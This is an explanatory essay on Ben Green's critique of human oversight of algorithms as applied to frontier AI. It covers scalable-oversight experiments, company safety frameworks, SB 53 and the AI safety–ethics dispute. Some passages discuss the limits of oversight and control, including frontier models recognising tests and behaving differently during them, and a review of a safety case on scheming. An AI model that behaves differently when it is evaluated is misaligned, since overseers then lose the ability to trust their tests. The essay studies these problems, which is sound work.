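This works because review improves accuracy only when people correct more of the AI's answers than they spoil. When the AI is 87.7% accurate, the share of its errors that people correct must be more than about seven times the share of its correct answers that they change to wrong ones. At 60.5% accuracy, it need only be more than about one and a half times. Green's judges and caseworkers had to look for an accurate algorithm's rare mistakes, while DeepMind's raters saw only cases in which mistakes were common.

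Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Only showing them the search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When people saw the reasoning and verdict too, they did much better than unaided people if the AI was right and worse if it was wrong. The search results and quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Google DeepMind had warned in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

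When a larger group of raters used the quotations, accuracy over the whole set reached 91.3%. People and AI together did better than the AI alone, even though the AI alone was better than the people alone. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues gives reason to doubt that this would happen.

Some of the gain may not last. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to report the results, and many of the raters had practice by then. In a later round, unaided individuals scored 82.7%, the quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and showing people the full output, with verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate. Sending the difficult sentences to people still helped, but the best kind of assistance had changed within a few rounds of one study.

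The method also does not correct the AI's confident mistakes. The study's figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, so the system accepted those answers without human review. They make up roughly three quarters of the errors that remain in the most accurate arrangement. This hardly matters for raising average accuracy, but a supervisor worried about rare and serious failures would want to know what those mistakes were.

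### When the output is a whole piece of work

Judging one sentence is a small task with a right answer, but people increasingly use frontier models to produce reports, analyses and software. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that human review of this kind of work defeats its own purpose. In their policing example, a facial-recognition system gives an officer a possible match, and the officer adds what she knows about the case. A general-purpose model asked to summarise a case file instead does the analyst's own job. To find an error in the summary, the analyst must already know what it should contain or work it out from the file, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

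Suppose a model summarizes ten witness statements and leaves out the one that places the suspect in another town. Every sentence in the summary may still be true, so a fact-checker that goes through it sentence by sentence may find nothing wrong. A detective would notice the omission only by reading the statements.

The argument is strong for work like this but too sweeping as a general rule. Checking work is often quicker than doing it. A person can confirm in seconds a quotation that took an hour to find. In the DeepMind study, people rated only about 15% of the sentences and still improved the total. Relins and Birks also overestimate how well people can oversee older tools. They call oversight of narrow AI "workable", but Green's evidence that people oversee algorithms badly comes almost entirely from narrow AI, including police facial recognition.

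Agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, make the trade-off sharper. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that effective oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work without supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a human in the loop "often impractical", partly because some decisions happen too fast.

Developers of frontier models now face this problem in their own work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of output will overwhelm reviewers well before it becomes too difficult for people to understand, which is the problem researchers on scalable oversight expected. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: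 "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also say there is no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the experiments above are better evidence of what could work than of what companies do.

Reviewers may also get worse at the job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, return to Bainbridge's point that operators lose skills when a machine does most of the work. When an agent repeatedly asks for permission, its user eventually stops reading the requests. Experienced programmers start to treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI help understood the library less well and were worse at finding bugs.

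DeepMind's raters improved with practice, but they were still judging the sentences themselves, whereas the programmers had handed over part of the work they would have learned from. An organisation that wants capable overseers may have to keep them doing some of the work unaided and accept that it will take longer.

### Where Green appears in this research

Most of this work resembles Green's argument without drawing on it. Jain et al. and Recchia et al. do not cite him, and Bowman et al. do not mention him in their main text. They reach the problem of over-reliance through psychology and research on human-computer interaction. Jain et al. do cite Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and say that effective oversight under it requires people and AI together to outperform either alone, although the Act sets no such test.

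A clear example of AI safety research citing Green is a footnote in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). The paper discusses what could happen when AI agents can bind themselves or their owners to a course of action, such as retaliating against an attack, and recommends keeping humans in the loop where the stakes are high. The footnote adds that including a human "does not itself guarantee control". It cites six works, including Green's 2022 paper and one he wrote with Chen, for the point that an algorithm can make human decisions worse. It also says that people have flaws of their own that AI might help them overcome.

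Hammond and colleagues also give an example that fits Green's critique of human oversight. In 2003 an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British plane in Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it instead.

Mitchell and colleagues give more attention to Green's question of whether reliable oversight is possible at all. They cite him as one of the few who have asked it, and cite him again when they complain that governance frameworks list the abilities overseers must have without addressing whether they can have them. Their work belongs as much to research on AI's present harms as to AI safety. Green used Google's dismissal of two researchers, one of whom was Margaret Mitchell, as evidence about tech ethics.

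### How far Green's doubts carry over

Green says much of his analysis also applies outside government, but he was writing about a fixed tool that gives one prediction about one person. A judge who ignores a bad risk score doesn't change the tool, whereas a rater's judgment during training changes the model.

Wilson and colleagues, who object to most talk of humans "in the loop", accept that training of this kind contains a real loop, but say such loops "are not designed to provide oversight". Bowman and colleagues would disagree, since by supervision they mean the labels and reward signals that raters supply. The dispute is partly about a word, but rating answers for training and overseeing decisions also fail differently. A mistaken rating doesn't send anyone to jail, as a mistaken court decision can, and developers can collect several ratings of the same answer and take the majority. But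 voting removes only the mistakes that raters make independently. If most of them trust a confidently stated falsehood, as Recchia's freelancers tended to, the training may teach it to a model that millions of people use.

Green's doubt that people can do a harder job than the one a machine took over applies more strongly to frontier models. The algorithms he studied were only slightly better than laypeople at predicting arrests, and they produced a number. A frontier model may know more than its overseer about the whole subject and produce more than she can read. But its developer has more freedom to redesign the overseer's task. A court cannot send a judge only the defendants about whom the algorithm is unsure without letting it decide the rest. DeepMind could send raters only the sentences of text its AI was unsure about, and could also pool raters and hide the AI's verdict from them.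 Those changes made a measurable difference, so the overseer's weakness depends partly on how the task is designed.

Green's complaint that oversight has no clear measure of success applies only partly here. The experiments had answer keys, so the researchers could tell exactly when a person had helped. But the keys come from experts, and Jain and colleagues expect such keys to become harder to obtain as models improve. For moral questions, there may be no good key even now. Scalable oversight is most needed on tasks where no person is better than the model, which is also where it is harder to test.

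Green also wanted agencies to test people and an algorithm together before relying on them. These experiments do that, more rigorously than anything he found in the 41 policies he reviewed. Companies do not always hold their own arguments to the same standard. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the company's safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe, asserted its premise about human oversight without demonstrating it. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors question the staff responsible for a piece of AI research and halt the work if the staff cannot explain it. That would put the burden of proof on the organisation that claims to have people in charge, as Green wanted.

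Green's remaining doubt is that good oversight helps to justify a system that should not exist, and better experiments cannot answer it. Researchers working on scalable oversight mostly assume that someone will build more capable models, and they study how to supervise them. If they succeed, those models will be easier to defend. People who think such models are worth having, or are coming anyway, will count that as a benefit. The objection is also harder to apply to a frontier model than to predictive policing, because one model has thousands of uses and a city council cannot vote on them all, though it can vote on some. Relins and Birks want police forces to stop using general-purpose models in operations until there is evidence of how the models behave in each kind of police work, and to prefer a narrow tool wherever one would do.

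## Company safety commitments and the dispute over which harms matter, 2023 to 2026

Green's test for a company's ethics board also suits the safety promises that AI companies have made since 2023. Applying it means asking who wrote the promises, who can enforce them, and what they changed. Green devised the test before these promises existed, so this use of it is an extrapolation.

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) cite Green's 2021 paper and three other works for the observation that companies favour words like "safety", "trust" and "responsibility" over political or justice-oriented language. They then counted the words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025.

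Only 16 of the articles contain "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those contain it once. In 2024, the peak year, "ethics" appeared seven times, "risk" 386 times and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. The article that used "ethics" most announced a new chief compliance officer, whose old job title at Uber included the word. "Ethics" was more common in research publications, where 31 of 180 used it or a variant. Two of the three that used it most had co-authors from outside OpenAI.

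Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engages in ethics-washing, but their word counts don't establish that, because OpenAI barely uses the language of ethics. If anything, the charge would be safety-washing, and proving it would require comparing what the company says about safety with what it does. Word counts can also mislead. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly because in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, the word means the rule a program uses to choose its actions.

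### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' promises with their conduct. Seven AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, reporting what the models can and cannot do, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

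The researchers drew 30 specific promises from the text. They scored a company 1 on a promise if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had kept it, and 0 if not. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The researchers gave a zero when they found no adequate public evidence, which is different from finding that a company broke its promise. The companies had not promised to publish anything except under the commitment on public reporting, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it guards its weights. Apple had also had only five months to meet its commitments. Wang and colleagues accept that the commitment on weights suited some signatories badly because those companies mostly do not develop models.

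Even OpenAI's score of 83% does not show what the commitments changed, because a company that already tested its models before 2023 would get full credit for testing them. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the companies would have done it anyway.

Nobody could enforce the commitments, because they carried no penalties and the White House set up no way to monitor them. The July text also covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a company could sign it without changing how it handled its existing products.

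### Safety frameworks and who can change them

Companies now make their most detailed promises in safety frameworks, published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A framework might name a capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, set a threshold for it, and list the safeguards the company must have before it releases a model that crosses the threshold.

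Thresholds address Green's complaint that ethics principles don't give engineers usable guidance. A threshold specifies what to test, and if the company publishes the results, outsiders can dispute them. Even Rost (2026), a severe critic of self-governance, credits the companies in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* with investing more in safety than any law required. Rost adds that several have delayed or restricted a release because of their own tests. The ethics boards Green wrote about had no power to make a company do this.

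Rost rates six ways of governing AI, from the rules on sentencing software to companies' voluntary commitments, against six standards drawn from political theory. The voluntary commitments fail four of the standards, including legitimacy and accountability, partly because companies revise them unilaterally. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, outside observers said it had weakened several commitments, and no outside body could demand a justification. These ratings are one analyst's and rest on one revision, so they don't show how often companies rewrite their frameworks or whether the changes tend to strengthen or weaken them.

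Companies wrote the first frameworks with little experience of testing for these capabilities, and a badly drawn threshold ought to change. But suppose a company has promised extra security for any model that gives "meaningful" help to a novice trying to make a weapon, and its new model meets that threshold a month before launch. The company could delay the launch, or it could decide that "meaningful" was too strict and replace it with "substantial". The change might be an honest correction, but outsiders would struggle to tell, and the people making it would have an interest in launching on time.

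Rost is more hopeful about COMPAS, the sentencing tool in *Loomis*, because a law could force the vendor to disclose how it works, which is a trade secret. Disclosure is less useful for a frontier model that can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Research that Rost cites found that some models recognise tests with up to 80% accuracy. Green wanted people and algorithms to be tested together, but those tests have the same problem, since they are informative only if the algorithm behaves the same way afterwards.

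### What the law adds

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes some of these promises enforceable. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer may still rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

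In the weapon-maker example, SB 53 would make the company explain publicly why it had changed "meaningful" to "substantial". The state could fine the company if it launched the model without either changing the framework or adding the promised security. But the company still writes its own promise, and as Rost points out, the law gives nobody the authority to stop a deployment.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

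Green designed institutional oversight for government agencies, not for companies that train frontier models, so the comparison in this table is an extrapolation and not his view.

| Institutional oversight | SB 53 | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that justifies the system before adoption | The company publishes its framework and summaries of its own assessments | Compulsory risk assessments and outside testing |
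| An outside body that can refuse | None | The government can block risky training |
| A test of whether people can supervise the system | None | Not among the measures |
| Public approval | None, though the public can read the documents | Not among the measures |
| Monitoring after adoption | Incident reports to the state | Evaluators inside the companies |
| Bans on uses that are unjust however accurate | None | Not among the measures |

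Amodei comes closest to Green on the power to refuse, though it would apply earlier than Green asked, before anyone has trained the model. That timing makes sense for a dangerous capability, since someone could steal or misuse a model before any agency adopts it. Outside testing is much less useful without such a power. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, but Rost notes that companies can withdraw their cooperation at any time and that the institute cannot block a release it considers unsafe.

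Public approval is the largest gap. Officials could not reasonably publish the details of how a model might help someone build a weapon, but they could use the kind of notice-and-comment procedure that Green recommends to ask the public whether companies should train such models, and on what conditions.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies may welcome expensive rules, for example, because smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them. The charge is not obviously right, since a power to block training would restrain Anthropic too, but much would depend on who set the thresholds. Green had a related worry about scientists continuing to regulate themselves after Asilomar. He wanted to give the public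 more control, whereas a charge of capture can equally be used to argue for fewer rules.

### Which harms count

Company frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, object that most have no threshold for discrimination. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would trigger safeguards, but one that consistently ranked Black job applicants lower would not. The two exceptions are the chipmaker NVIDIA, which sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee for review, and the AI company Cohere, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

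This objection is part of a longer dispute between researchers on catastrophic risk and critics associated with FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, who study the harms AI already does. The critics' best-known charge is that concern about catastrophic risk is a distraction. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) summarises the charge as the claim that focusing on unlikely disasters draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, and delays justice for them until someone has dealt with a speculative future.

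Silva and Oduro go further and argue that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed, not how severely. The best evidence for this comes from safety measures themselves. Several studies found that toxicity filters and alignment training harm speakers of African American English. The studies still presented this as an ethics problem.

Researchers on catastrophic risk reply that extinction is larger than any other harm and cannot be undone. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said much the same when a reporter asked him about the risks described in the paper that led to Timnit Gebru's dismissal from Google. On this view, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people counts as 80 million expected deaths, and the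 work has to start before the evidence is complete because nobody can learn from extinction and try again.

The critics can answer that nobody knows whether the chance is 1% or a thousandth of that, which would reduce the figure to 80,000, and that whoever chooses the probability sets the priorities. That is a fair point about the arithmetic, but an uncertain risk may still be large. Some of these dangers are also not distant. Rost cites British government tests in which frontier models completed cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with more than ten years' experience.

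The critics also face a complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, that criticism of whole social systems is hard to turn into engineering. A demand that a model be "just" does not specify what to change in its training. Green made nearly the same complaint about corporate ethics principles. The critics can point out that their field has produced practical tools, such as bias audits and datasheets that document where training data came from, and that NVIDIA included discrimination in a framework. They can also draw on Green's 2021 paper to argue that whether to build a system, and who should decide, are not engineering questions.

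Silva and Oduro provide data for checking part of the distraction charge, having used language models to help classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. But ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213, and their share stayed between 5% and 7%. At these conferences, safety research grew alongside ethics research rather than replacing it.

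Little of the safety research was about catastrophe either. Studies of how models work internally, attempts to make them misbehave, and training to align them made up 72% of it. Only 28 of 2,182 papers covered control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests or biological risk. The charge of distraction applies more to governments and companies than to the conferences. Britain's institute had "safety" in its name until February 2025, and Rost notes that its remit excludes bias and discrimination.

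Silva and Oduro also found that only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a paper that mentions only catastrophic risk does not count as mentioning harm to people. Studies of social bias in language models also usually count as ethics papers. Silva and Oduro acknowledge the problem with bias research, so they separately checked the abstracts' vocabulary. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms.

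### How far apart the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. In 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the links between the two fields. When the researchers removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 90.7%.

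Researchers tend to write papers with others in their field, so some separation is normal. The camps also overlap. By the study's classification, 51% of authors with at least two papers had done work that matched the vocabulary of both fields.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, asked instead whether AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss each other's arguments. They had a language model score 3,555 papers and checked a sample of the results themselves. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the rest, 72 mostly set the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to bridge them, and 32 rejected the other field's approach outright. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach, but only 1.48% of ethics papers did so.

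The dispute is therefore much more heated in public than in the research. "Disengaged" is a harsh word for many of these papers, though. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as deliberate refusal, but their scores can only show that a paper doesn't discuss a topic, and a paper on fairness in lending has no obligation to discuss rogue AI.

They also found much common ground. Researchers in both fields worry about models that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. The fields overlap most directly on value alignment, where safety researchers develop ways to train values into a model and ethics researchers ask whose values those should be. Roytburg and Miller also point to the supervision of complex systems as an overlap, which ethics researchers study as accountability and safety researchers study as scalable oversight. Green studies this subject, and researchers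 from both fields already cite him on it.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose settling the dispute by counting research as AI safety whenever it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is bias or terrorism. Funders and governments would then judge each project on its merits and listen to both kinds of researcher. This would make it harder for an official to dismiss discrimination as "not safety", but the official would still have to decide how to weigh a harm that is certainly happening against a much larger one that may never happen, which is the main thing the two sides disagree about. A broader definition could also make companies' promises vaguer. Wilfley and colleagues found that OpenAI's website already uses "safety" to cover related concerns.

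### Green's work in 2025 and 2026

A list of Green's public work up to October 2026, on the website of the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, includes no statement on catastrophic risk or on frontier companies' safety promises. There is therefore no basis for counting him as either a critic or a supporter of catastrophic-risk research, even though he writes about people whom algorithms are harming now.

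Green's recent essays are about AI in government. In *DOGE Plan to Push AI Across the US Federal Government*, Green (2025) attacked the "AI-first strategy" of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. He recalled that Michigan's unemployment agency had adopted software to find fraud, and that 93% of the supposed fraud cases were wrong. He and his colleagues had also asked computer scientists to write programs that advise whether people qualify for bankruptcy relief. The programs were full of legal mistakes, yet 79% of the computer scientists said they would be comfortable with their program replacing a judge.

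Three months later, Green (2025), in *Using AI to Reform Government is Much Harder Than it Looks*, argued that before adopting any AI tool, governments should demand concrete evidence that it is reliable for its purpose, that staff find it useful, and that it improves their decisions. This is close to the first half of institutional oversight, though here he does not ask for public approval. His claim that AI could not manage the full work of a software engineer has dated badly, as companies such as Anthropic and Google now report that AI writes most of their new code. His demand for evidence does not depend on that claim.

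Most of his public statements since then concern data centres. In February 2026 he told Michigan lawmakers that they were straining the power grid (Hindi, 2026, *Are data centers straining Michigan's power grid?*). That August he told the *Wall Street Journal* that there was a disconnect between data centres' promises and their willingness to follow regulations (Hindi, 2026, *Can tech companies win over communities skeptical of AI data centers?*). This resembles his earlier complaint about tech ethics, but these promises are about being a good neighbour, not about dangerous models.

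Green's second book, *Algorithmic Realism*, came out in October 2026. The publisher describes it as a practical guide for data scientists who want to serve social justice, and says it asks them to start from real-world problems instead of mathematical models. Data scientists could follow that advice whether or not they thought AI might one day cause a catastrophe.
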